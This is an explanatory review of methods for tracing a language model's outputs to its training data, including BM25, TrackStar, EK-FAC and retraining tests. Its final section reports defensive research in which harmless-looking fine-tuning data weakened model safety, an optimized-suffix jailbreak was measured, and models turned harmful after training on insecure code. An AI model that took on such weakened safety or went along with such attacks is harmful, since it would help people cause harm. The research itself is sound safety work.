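The comparison with LogIX is the fairest because LogIX and dattri-LLM both compressed each layer's gradient to 64 × 64. Kronfluence and Bergson used full-size curvature matrices, which take far more time and memory. Plain gradient products don't need these matrices, and Bergson also completed the 110-billion-parameter run with them, processing 4.9 sequences per second compared with 6.9 for dattri-LLM.

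That run was a speed test with four queries and 512 sequences of 512 tokens, and Liu and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of its scores. At 5.6 sequences per second, the same four GPUs would need about 21 months to process C4.

### Searching for exact text

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of training tokens within seconds because it looks only for passages of the model's output that appear word for word in the training data. An index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a program can find a phrase the way a person finds a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the remaining range, so about 42 comparisons are enough to search 4 trillion tokens.

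The search uses no gradients or embeddings and does not estimate influence. For the output "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", it would find all four copies of a page containing that sentence and treat them alike, whether or not the model had already learned the fact when it trained on each one. It would miss the page about the discoverer of radium. A long match is good evidence that a passage was in the training data, which may be all a copyright holder needs to know. A short match, such as "was born in", appears on so many pages that it is almost no evidence of where the answer came from.

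## Finding the documents behind a fact

Fact tracing means finding the training examples that taught a model to state a particular fact. It is a popular test of attribution because researchers can check whether a document supports a fact without retraining the model. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues built the first quantitative benchmark for the task and found that BM25, which does not use the model, beat both gradient-based and embedding-based attribution.

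### The 2022 benchmark

A pretrained model may have read a fact in thousands of places, and nobody knows which mattered. Akyürek and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching a model new facts. They fine-tuned mT5-base, which has 580 million parameters, on about 1.56 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences, each with a name blanked out for the model to fill in. They tested the model on simpler sentences, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___". They kept only the test sentences for which the right answer was outside the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning and ranked first afterwards. For each of these, they treated the training sentences that state the fact as its true sources.

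For each query, TracIn took about 15 minutes of GPU time to score a few hundred examples, so scoring the full set would have taken roughly six weeks. Compressing the gradients would have sped this up, but the researchers couldn't then have told whether a bad result came from the method or from the compression. They therefore ranked only the true sources, BM25's top 100 results, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 random ones for each query.

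Leaving out most of the wrong sentences can only improve a method's results. BM25 gained nothing from it, because its own top results were all included. So any method that lost to BM25 on this short list would also have lost on the full set. These are the mean reciprocal ranks (MRR):

| Method | Using the pretrained model | Using the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| TracIn | 0.624 | 0.486 |
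| Embeddings | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| TracIn and embeddings added together | 0.677 | 0.585 |

With its default settings, BM25 outperformed the other methods, which used the best layers and settings the researchers could find. For the Husain query, TracIn's second and third results were about other people named Husain.

TracIn did better with checkpoints from pretraining, which predate the fine-tuning run that taught the model these facts, so it was probably partly measuring how similar two texts are. The embeddings worked best when taken from the model's lowest layer, which also suggests that they mostly matched words.

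BM25 benefited from names shared by a query and its sources. To reduce this advantage, Akyürek and colleagues made a second dataset about invented entities whose names vary, so that "entity-4" may also appear as "IV-entity". On this dataset, TracIn had an MRR of 1.00, embeddings 0.996 and BM25 0.877, though the short list again inflated the scores of TracIn and the embeddings.

With real facts, BM25 still outperforms other methods on newer models. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, repeated the test with 285 facts and 5,000 irrelevant examples. On the language model Pythia-1B, BM25 had an MRR of 0.680, compared with 0.350 for the best of six other methods.

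### TrackStar step by step

Chang and colleagues presented TrackStar at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It combines several corrections from earlier work and adds one of its own. For each text, the method does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss for all parameters except the token embeddings, summed over the text's tokens. For a query, it counts only the tokens of the completion.
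2. It divides each entry by √V, the optimizer's estimate of that entry's usual size.
3. It divides the model's weights into 16 groups, by depth and by type of layer, and compresses the gradient of each group to 64 × 64 numbers. This gives 65,536 numbers in total.
4. It multiplies the result by R^(−½), where R is a matrix that stands in for the Hessian.
5. It scales the vector to length one.

The score is the dot product of the document's vector and the query's. The new part is the mixture of query and document matrices that Chang and colleagues use as R:

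R = λ R_queries + (1 − λ) R_documents

Suppose that each gradient has only two entries, the first for wording that all the prompts share and the second for a particular fact. A query has the gradient (10, 1). Document A only resembles the prompt's wording and has the gradient (1, 0), while document B only states the fact and has the gradient (0, 1). Across the documents, the average square of each entry is 1. Across the queries, the average square is 100 for the wording entry and 0.01 for the fact entry, because few other queries concern that fact.

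| Document | Score with R_documents alone | Score with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A, similar wording | 0.995 | 0.33 |
| B, states the fact | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Using the queries' matrix alone would greatly magnify any direction that is rare among the queries, including noise. Chang and colleagues set λ so that the mixture gives less weight to roughly the 1,000 strongest directions in the queries' gradients. λ was 0.90 for single Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for C4, whose longer documents have larger gradients. Because the mixture includes the queries' matrix, the method needs a set of similar queries. For a single unusual output, a developer would have to use the documents' matrix alone, which Chang and colleagues found slightly less accurate.

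### From 300 distractors to 19.6 million sentences

Chang and colleagues trained three models on C4, with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They wrote prompts for 97 kinds of fact, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and the models completed 16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4% of them correctly. For attribution they chose 5,415 queries, balanced between facts that appear rarely in C4 and those that appear often. Each query paired a prompt with the correct answer, whether or not the model would have given it.

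The first test used 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with an average of 2.5 supporting each fact. Earlier studies had ranked each query's true sources against only about 300 distractors. When Chang and colleagues repeated that easier test, TRAK's MRR was 0.401, similar to the figure Park and colleagues had reported. On all 19.6 million sentences, it was 0.001.

Part of the drop comes from the larger number of distractors. Suppose a method ranks 1% of unrelated sentences above the best supporting one. With 300 distractors, three rank above it and the reciprocal rank is 0.25. With 19.6 million, 196,000 rank above it and the reciprocal rank is close to zero. Testing on a short list therefore can't distinguish this method from one that would work on a whole corpus.

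However, TrackStar had an MRR of 0.365 in the same search, so the number of sentences isn't the only reason. Chang and colleagues mainly blame the way TRAK weights tokens. TRAK uses the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct token. The two gradients are related by

gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds

When the model gives a token a probability of 0.98, the log-odds gradient is 50 times as long as the loss gradient. Multiplying each token's gradient by 1 − p would remove this difference, but TRAK multiplies the whole text's score by a single average. When Chang and colleagues applied 1 − p to each token instead, the MRR rose from 0.001 to 0.122. They also attribute TRAK's low score partly to its lack of unit normalization.

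### Which corrections mattered

Chang and colleagues ran the Wikipedia search with different combinations of corrections on the 8-billion-parameter model. Tail-patch scores are in percentage points.

| Method | Divided by √V | Matrix R | Scaled to length one | MRR | Recall at 10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | no | documents | no | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| Gradient product | no | none | no | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.35 |
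| Gradient cosine | no | none | yes | 0.266 | 0.358 | 0.65 |
| Cosine with R | no | documents | yes | 0.290 | 0.399 | 0.85 |
| Cosine with √V | yes | none | yes | 0.300 | 0.413 | 0.71 |
| Cosine with both | yes | documents | yes | 0.295 | 0.406 | 0.87 |
| TrackStar | yes | mixture | yes | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.90 |

Unit normalization made the largest difference to MRR. The optimizer correction and the ordinary matrix R have largely the same effect, as expected, because both approximate the same Hessian. The mixture raised the MRR by 0.07 but the tail-patch score by only 0.03 points, so it mainly helped to find supporting sentences.

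Even so, BM25 and Gecko, a text-embedding model, were far better than TrackStar at finding sentences that support a fact, with MRRs of 0.592 and 0.620. Their results had less effect on the model, with tail-patch scores of 0.41 and 0.31, against 0.90 for TrackStar's. Even the sentences known to support each fact scored 0.52. TrackStar also had the highest tail-patch score when Chang and colleagues reworded the prompts in two other ways.

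### Searching all of C4

The second test searched all 365 million of the models' training documents, and a language model judged which results supported each fact.

| Method | Tail-patch score | MRR | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 2.11 | 0.338 | 0.515 |
| Gradient cosine with √V | 1.95 | 0.252 | 0.393 |
| Gradient product with √V | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| BM25 | 0.83 | 0.687 | 0.845 |
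| Gecko | 0.54 | 0.636 | 0.826 |

In a search through 365 million documents, TrackStar placed a supporting document in the top ten for about half of the facts, while BM25 did so for 84.5%. But a training step on one of TrackStar's results raised the probability of the correct answer 2.5 times as much as a step on one of BM25's. Without unit normalization, TrackStar often returned long, irrelevant documents.

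### Influential documents that do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues examined the documents TrackStar retrieved from C4. For facts mentioned in 100 to 1,000 documents, nearly 40% of the top ten results supported the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of the name of one of its two entities. Across all queries, 62% of results contained at least part of the answer's name. Such documents may make the model more likely to give a common answer, such as "English" for a question about language, whoever the question is about.

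For rare facts, the model seems to predict the answer from names. One query was "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of: Addis Ababa". The top result was a biography of Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. The second was a comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in its title. Neither mentions Shumye, but both link his first name to Ethiopia or its capital. The model answered correctly, but may well have done so without having learned anything about Shumye.

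Other documents support an answer indirectly. For the query "Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema had the following native language: Dutch", the top result is a family history that says he was born in Amsterdam. It doesn't mention his language, so it doesn't count as a supporting document, although most readers would infer from it that his native language was Dutch.

Some results are unrelated to the query. The top document for a query about the city where Cadillac was founded was an advertisement for a comedy podcast. Chang and colleagues often found long or repetitive pages among these errors, and suspect that many weak similarities added up to a high score.

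Retrieval also returned fewer supporting documents for the most frequently mentioned facts. Some of these facts came from faulty data, such as the prompt "City is located in the following country:". The model had also probably learned many common facts early in training, so their gradients at the final checkpoint were small.

Chang and colleagues then traced the wrong answers that the model gave to 1,592 queries. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a document that supported the answer, often because the answer was acceptable. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the dataset expected "comedian". Partial matches were much more common, which again suggests that the model was guessing. Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to check which facts their small models had learned from particular sentences. They also found that most top results named only one of the two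 entities.

### What the tail-patch score can show

Perhaps BM25 finds texts that only look relevant, while TrackStar finds those that influence the model. Li, Le and colleagues report a similar split on fine-tuning data. A language model rated RepSim's results more relevant than LoGra's, but RepSim's had a much lower tail-patch score. They therefore argue that relevance alone is not enough for attribution.

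The problem is that the tail-patch score closely resembles the scores it is used to judge. In a single step with learning rate η, the optimizer moves the parameters by about −η∇L(d)/√V. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, that probability changes by approximately

η p × ∇L(q) · (∇L(d)/√V)

This is a gradient product at the final checkpoint, where TrackStar also computes its gradients. We should therefore expect a gradient method to do well on this test and BM25 to do worse, as it does.

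But the test isn't entirely circular, because the gradient product in the C4 table scored only 0.04 even though it is closer to this formula than TrackStar is. Chang and colleagues were surprised that unit normalization raised the tail-patch score, because normalization penalizes documents with large overall effects and the tail-patch score doesn't. They conclude that normalization removes noise. Another possible reason is that their optimizer, Adafactor, normally caps the size of each update. If it did so here, the extra length of a very long gradient would have added little to a document's tail-patch score.

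Separating the facts that the model already knew from those it didn't reveals a more serious problem. These are the tail-patch scores from the Wikipedia test:

| Retrieved sentences | Facts the model got right | Facts the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Known supporting sentences | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| BM25 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| TrackStar | 0.69 | 1.42 |

The training examples TrackStar retrieved affected the model more than twice as much as the supporting sentences did for facts the model got right, but only 1.3 times as much for facts it got wrong. Supporting sentences therefore probably score low partly because the model has already learned the facts in them.

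TrackStar's advantage also doesn't extend to every model. In the Wikipedia test in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, the documents BM25 selected affected a small model much more than those TrackStar selected, although the test used TrackStar without its query-specific correction.

Some support for the distinction doesn't depend on tail-patching. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 2022 benchmark, then removed documents and retrained it. Removing the documents TRAK chose lowered the model's accuracy on the corresponding facts more than removing the labelled sources did. So documents that don't state a fact can help a model learn it, but a high tail-patch score is weak evidence that a particular document helped.

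### Facts with only one possible source

Researchers can use invented facts to check whether a low-scoring document was really unimportant. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. The functions' names were new to the model's vocabulary, so it can't have learned their values anywhere else. These documents support the facts, and the model learned the values from them, so a method that misses them is wrong about both support and influence.

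Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. For a fact with N documents, they measured the share that appeared in the top N results. BM25 found all of them, while EK-FAC found 59% on average, TrackStar 14% and a plain gradient product 7%. They then added distractors, short texts that copy the format of the queries but describe other functions. BM25 still found 96%, but EK-FAC fell to 6% and TrackStar to 3%. BM25's lead in fact tracing therefore can't come entirely from retrieving supporting documents that had no influence on the model.

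Yu and colleagues blame what they call dilution. Only a few tokens in each document state the function's value, and the document's score averages their contributions with those of all the other tokens. Saturation makes this worse because the model has usually learned to predict the value well, which shrinks the contribution of those few tokens.

They therefore used log-odds gradients, which don't shrink in this way, and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. The gradient product then found 100% of the documents without distractors and 99% with them, while TrackStar fell from 96% to 13%. Yu and colleagues suspect, but did not verify, that TrackStar's normalization favours the distractors because they are so short.

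Log-odds gradients helped here, although Chang and colleagues attribute TRAK's failure to them. The difference may lie in which tokens a model predicts confidently. In Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned models, these include the answers to the queries, but in ordinary text they also include the endings of common phrases, which carry no information about a particular fact. The new scoring did less well on a second task, where the model learned invented rules for sorting objects. EK-FAC, the best gradient method on average, improved from 19% to 55%, while BM25 again found everything.

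BM25 gets perfect results in large part because the functions in these tests have unique names and each sorting rule has its own set of words. A corpus that described the same function under several names would be a harder test.

### Questions that require reasoning

Some outputs have no supporting document in the usual sense. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and, for comparison, 40 that required simple mathematical reasoning, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 step by step or finding the slope of a line through two points.

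They then looked for the answers in the 500 highest-scoring documents for each question, using keywords, a larger language model and manual checks:

| Questions | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the 5 million documents contained answers to individual steps, but these documents did not rank in the top 500. Missing answers therefore do not fully explain the low figures for reasoning.

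The influential documents more often showed how to solve the problem. Documents giving a formula or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas a document's scores for different factual questions were mostly unrelated. Ruis and colleagues mostly found no such correlation for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, although the layout of the worked steps seemed to explain some of the correlation.

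They conclude that the models learned procedures from many documents instead of retrieving memorized answers. Searching for the numbers in a question would miss most of the documents that helped the model answer it, since a page explaining slopes may not contain those numbers.

The main limitation is that 5 million documents are only a small sample of the pretraining data. The models could have relied on rare documents that contained the exact solutions but were not in the sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, because the influential documents were clearly relevant and the scores were consistent across questions. The researchers also ignored the data used to fine-tune the models, and EK-FAC covered only part of each network.

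### Support and influence in larger models

Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and during training. They take this to mean that more capable models depend more on documents that actually state a fact. Larger models also know more facts, but that alone does not explain the trend, because in the 8-billion-parameter model, TrackStar's MRR was slightly lower for facts the model knew (0.358) than for those it got wrong (0.379).

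Compression probably hides part of the improvement, because longer vectors would have helped the largest model more than the two smaller ones.

Ruis and colleagues' results seem to point the other way, but they are weak evidence about the effect of size because the two models were given different sets of questions. The answer appeared for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. Only 16 questions were in both sets, and the larger model's were more obscure, such as one about when the Beinecke Library opened.

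Grosse and colleagues found that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. This seems to conflict with the finding that models rely on documents that state the fact, but both can be true if larger models depend less on shared wording. Such a model could learn from a page that states the fact in different words, as well as from one that shares only a theme with the query. Ruis and colleagues often found the answer to a factual question in a document in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese.

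## Testing the scores against retraining

Fact-tracing tests show whether a method finds documents that state an answer, but only retraining without those documents can show whether the model needed them to produce it. Retraining once for every document is impractical, so researchers remove thousands of related sentences at once, retrain, and check what the new model can no longer do.

### Removing a property and retraining

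Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and removed every sentence they could find that contained it. They trained one GPT-2-style model on the full corpus and another on the remaining sentences. Then they kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences are the most likely reason for the difference. A good attribution method should rank the removed sentences highly for these items.

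The grammar tests use pairs of sentences, and a model is correct if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The fact tests offer between 5 and 60 possible answers, and a model knows a fact only if it ranks the right answer first under three different wordings. Precision at 10 is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that have the property. These are the results for the largest models, with the ungrammatical version of each example in brackets:

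| Property | Example | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy after removal | Precision at 10, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few (all) cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? (Which ran girls?) | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing (I'm playing) anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself (herself) | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
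| Facts, web and archive text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | as above | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Even the lowest of these precision figures is far above chance. If 50 sentences in a sample of 5 million mention both halves of a fact, a random ranking would have a precision of 0.001%. Still, for a typical fact, most of the top ten sentences did not mention both halves.

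Of the three gradient-based methods, K-FAC performed best on all four grammatical properties. TrackStar performed best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, and the plain cosine similarity of gradients was consistently the worst. Curvature corrections therefore help in tests that involve retraining as well as in tests that involve finding supporting documents.

The precision figures come from a ranking that uses both sentences in a pair:

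contrast(d) = score(d, correct sentence) − score(d, incorrect sentence)

This removes whatever the two sentences share. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but it did not work well for reflexives and negative polarity items. Someone tracing an output of those last two kinds would also need to write a suitable wrong version of it.

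The contrast has odd effects on BM25. For reflexives, BM25 reached 100% precision, presumably because the two sentences differ only in a word such as "himself", which also identifies the removed sentences. It matched the best gradient method on wh-islands and did worse on everything else, including facts. For "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in Kraków", the shared words contribute equally to both scores and cancel, so a page about Warsaw's trams scores as highly as a page about Curie's birth there. BM25 improved substantially when it used only the correct sentence, so this result doesn't contradict its lead in fact tracing.

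For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two entities in the fact, and 19% named both. Counted separately, 22% were fragments with no finite verb, such as the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame unit normalization, which gives a single name more weight when the text contains little else.

Facts were also hard to remove. The full Wikipedia model answered correctly on about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported, and the second model got only 261 of those wrong. The second model also got about 160 facts right that the first had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that this happens because removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, stops it from competing with Prague as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. The second model may have still got the other 400 or so facts right because the filter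 missed some sentences, or because the model could guess answers from names.

Some of the test's limits probably make the methods look better than they are. The researchers searched 5 million sampled sentences plus all the sentences about each fact. A full search would include many more sentences that mention only Warsaw, which would probably lower precision. Other limits make the methods look worse than they are. For rarer entities, the filter also removed sentences that named only one half of the fact, yet the test counted these as misses.

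The study also trained each model only once, and the two models in each comparison read their data in different orders, so some test items may have changed from right to wrong by chance. The existential "there" result is the most vulnerable to chance, because accuracy fell by only seven points and the 86% figure is based on the few items that changed.

### Useful sentences without the property

Precision at 10 counts every sentence without the property as a mistake. But "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the apparent mistakes in the grammar tests contained partial cues like this. To find out whether such sentences matter, researchers have to remove them and retrain the model.

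In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested attribution scores against retraining for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to score every sentence. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly showed the rule and selected the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained without those 60,000, keeping the starting parameters and the order of the remaining data the same. In total, they trained 270 models with different groups of sentences removed.

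Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It was also larger than the loss from removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25. The researchers measured accuracy on sentence pairs they had not used for scoring, so the method had not simply found sentences that matched the test items.

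The effects were also specific to each phenomenon. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by 0.3. One chosen sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," helped with a rule about which noun a reflexive refers to when the subject contains a relative clause, although the sentence has no relative clause. In the 11 phenomena where the comparison was possible, the chosen sentences met the rule's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones.

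For five phenomena, the researchers could also remove 60,000 sentences that directly showed the rule, which did less damage than removing the indirect ones. The comparison is uneven because they chose the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones by score. Many other direct sentences also stayed in the corpus and could have made up for the loss.

These results are the best evidence that gradient-based scores can identify text that matters to a language model trained from scratch. They also suggest that Sindlinger and colleagues' precision figures understate how often the methods find influential sentences. But the evidence concerns 60,000 sentences at a time. Dai and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect, and it is even weaker evidence that the sentence ranked first mattered more than the one ranked thousandth.

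The additional loss also tended to be larger where a model's original accuracy was lower (correlation −0.78). Two of the phenomena with the largest losses had original accuracies of 55% and 31%, where 50% is chance. For those two, removal may have changed how the model responded to the test's sentence templates more than its knowledge of a rule.

### Agreement between families of methods

Retraining is too expensive for most models, so a developer might instead look for agreement between attribution methods. Schoenegger and Roth tested whether 12 methods agree. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets, which covered general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. Each method then ranked the same 1,000 training documents for each query.

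The rankings from gradient-based and embedding-based methods barely correlated. In a less demanding test, Schoenegger and Roth drew 2,000 random pairs of documents for each query and used one method's scores to predict which document in each pair another method would rank higher. Random guessing would have an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for some pairs of methods from the same family. For example, it was 0.56 on the general instructions for two gradient-based methods, one adjusted for Adam and the other for the Hessian. Among pairs from different families, only word matching paired with external embedding models was above 0.65.

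Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more while disagreeing on the full ranking. Their main example is a plain gradient product and a Hessian-adjusted one, which had high pairwise accuracy but almost no average rank correlation. However, the pairwise test fits a separate weight for each query, and this weight can be negative, so a method that reverses another's order counts as a perfect predictor of it. If two methods order 75% of pairs the same way, their rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. High pairwise accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the methods agree on some queries and reverse each other's order on others. A developer who uses one method to choose candidates for the other would sometimes keep the documents that the other ranks lowest.

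Even without reversals, moderate agreement isn't enough for a shortlist from a large corpus. Suppose that a cheap and an expensive method both give normally distributed scores, and that the cheap one picks 10,000 candidates from C4's 365 million documents. The table shows how often the shortlist would contain the document that the expensive method ranks first:

| Pairs that both methods order the same way | Chance that the shortlist contains the top document |
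|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 65% | 6% |
| 75% | 58% |
| 85% | over 99% |

Real scores often have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so these figures are only a guide. But they show why a shortlist from BM25 or an embedding model approximates a gradient search poorly, unless the developer is mainly looking for documents that state a fact.

Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing candidates with a method from the same family as the final method. For gradient-based methods, a plain gradient product could choose the candidates without the curvature correction, but it would still need a gradient for every document, which takes most of the computation. A small encoder trained to imitate gradient scores, like Influcoder, would be faster, but the study didn't include one.

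The study had no retraining results to compare the scores with, so we can't tell from it which family is right when they disagree. When Schoenegger and Roth read the top documents for some queries, BM25 often seemed to match repeated phrases in the prompts. The gradient-based and embedding-based methods more often grouped examples that called for similar behaviour. Some of these methods, for example, grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. The study covers only fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, and agreement could be different for pretraining data.

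### Why single-document scores are unstable

Random variation between training runs is one reason not to rely on the score of a single document. Lee and colleagues' rankings, for example, changed almost completely from one run to the next.

Suppose that a page lowers the query's loss by 0.001, and that the loss varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a researcher trains m models with the page and m without it, the standard error of the difference is 0.02 × √(2/m). To bring this down to half the effect, they need

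m = 8 × (0.02/0.001)² = 3,200

so 6,400 training runs in all. If 100 such pages have separate effects that add up to 0.1, one run with them and one without is enough. The random variation stays the same while the effect becomes 100 times as large, so the number of runs needed falls by a factor of up to 10,000. This is why Dai and colleagues could get clear results from five runs per group.

Redundancy is another reason. Removing one of several pages with the same information changes little, as with the four Curie pages. As a corpus grows, any given document is more likely to have a substitute.

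In a 2026 study of image generators, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found an extreme case. They removed one part of a model's training data and regenerated an image as if the model had never seen that part (Yavuz, 2026, *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*). In one example, they did this for each of 744 artists in turn. For models trained on large datasets, no single removal changed the image much. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) attributes this to the disappearance of the connection between the image and individual parts of the data, not to a lack of tools for finding it.

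The finding is about images and may not apply equally to text, because a language model can learn a rare fact from a handful of pages, and removing those pages can erase it. It also concerns removing only one source at a time. Removing all 744 artists together would eliminate even a picture that survives the removal of any one of them.

Adding up scores for separate documents doesn't solve the problem, because documents interact. The sum can be too low or too high, as these invented effects on the query's loss show:

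| Pages | Remove A | Remove B | Sum | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both say that Curie was born in Warsaw | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| A says that Curie discovered radium, B that its discoverer was born in Warsaw | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

In the first case, either page can replace the other. In the second, the model needs both pages to work out the answer, so removing either one has the same effect as removing both.

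### Pooling scores by category

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) responded to these problems by scoring categories of text. They used classifiers to sort most of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus by 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 categories, such as forum questions about social life. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, 5.68 million in total, and scored them with TrackStar. A category's score for a benchmark is the average over its sampled documents and the benchmark's questions.

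Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. With 10,000 documents, the typical error in the average is 100 times smaller than in a single score. But errors that the documents share don't cancel. If unit normalization favours short texts, it will raise the average of every category that consists mainly of short texts. Averages can also hide opposing effects within a category, because the scores of strong proponents and strong opponents cancel.

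The study compared four multiple-choice benchmarks: social reasoning, science reasoning, social-science knowledge, and knowledge of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The category scores for the last three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, but with those for social reasoning at only 0.06 to 0.22. Documentation scored highly for those three benchmarks. Customer-support text about literature was by far the highest-scoring category for social reasoning, at 16 standard deviations above the average category, but it scored below average for the other three.

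That category is unexpected, and the style of its documents may matter more than their subject. They average 245 words, contain a lot of dialogue and often use "I" and "you". The scores are averages per document, taken from equal samples, although the largest category is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. A small category can therefore rank first while contributing little to the model overall.

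To check the scores, the researchers used unlearning. For each topic, they compared the damage from forgetting the highest-scoring documents with the damage from forgetting random documents on the same topic. They repeated this for 24 topics with three random seeds:

| Benchmark | Additional loss of accuracy, median |
|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 1.60 points |
| STEM knowledge | 0.20 points |
| Social-science knowledge | 0.17 points |
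| Science reasoning | −0.26 points |

Only the result for social reasoning is clear. The confidence interval for STEM knowledge includes zero, the figure for social-science knowledge isn't statistically significant, and for science reasoning the random documents mattered slightly more. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), the preprint of the same study, calls this partial validation.

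This comparison also keeps the topic fixed, so it tests whether the scores pick out the right documents within a topic. It doesn't directly test the more important claim, that categories with high average scores matter more than those with low ones. Testing that would require making the model forget whole categories with different average scores and comparing the damage.

Unlearning is also a weaker test than retraining, because a model that has learned to suppress an ability may differ from one that never acquired it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, note that suppressed behaviour can return when a model trains on unrelated facts, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge.

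### Using the scores to choose data

Developers can also test attribution by using its scores to choose training data. Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, and content filters have trouble finding the examples responsible. To find them in Tulu 3, a large set of fine-tuning examples, *Follow the Gradient* compared each example's gradient with the gradients of unsafe answers from another dataset. It then removed the 20% of examples that were most similar and fine-tuned three models on the rest.

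They then attacked the models by adding an optimized string of tokens to harmful requests. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three training runs. The AI judge was a language model that read each example and rated its safety, and the researchers removed the 20% with the worst ratings:

| Model | All the data | Filtered by an AI judge | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
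| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient filter also outperformed both random removal of examples and an earlier gradient-based filter, and the models mostly kept their other abilities. The comparison with random removal matters most for attribution because it rules out smaller training sets alone as the reason the models became safer.

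All the gradients came from a different model, with 0.6 billion parameters, so the scores must partly reflect which examples weaken safety in language models generally. This is useful for filtering, but the results provide little evidence about how any one of the three models acquired a particular behaviour.

In a separate test, *Follow the Gradient* used models that had become harmful in unrelated conversations after training on insecure code. It measured how often a random example of insecure code had gradients closer to the models' harmful answers than a random example of secure code did. This happened 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model, against 50% by chance. So the gradients contained some information about the link between the code and the harmful answers, though for Qwen it was weak.

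The researchers also looked for patterns in what the filter had removed from Tulu 3. Maths examples with failed program runs and arithmetic word problems were overrepresented. The researchers call these patterns "suggestive rather than established", because they didn't remove each kind of example separately and retrain the model.

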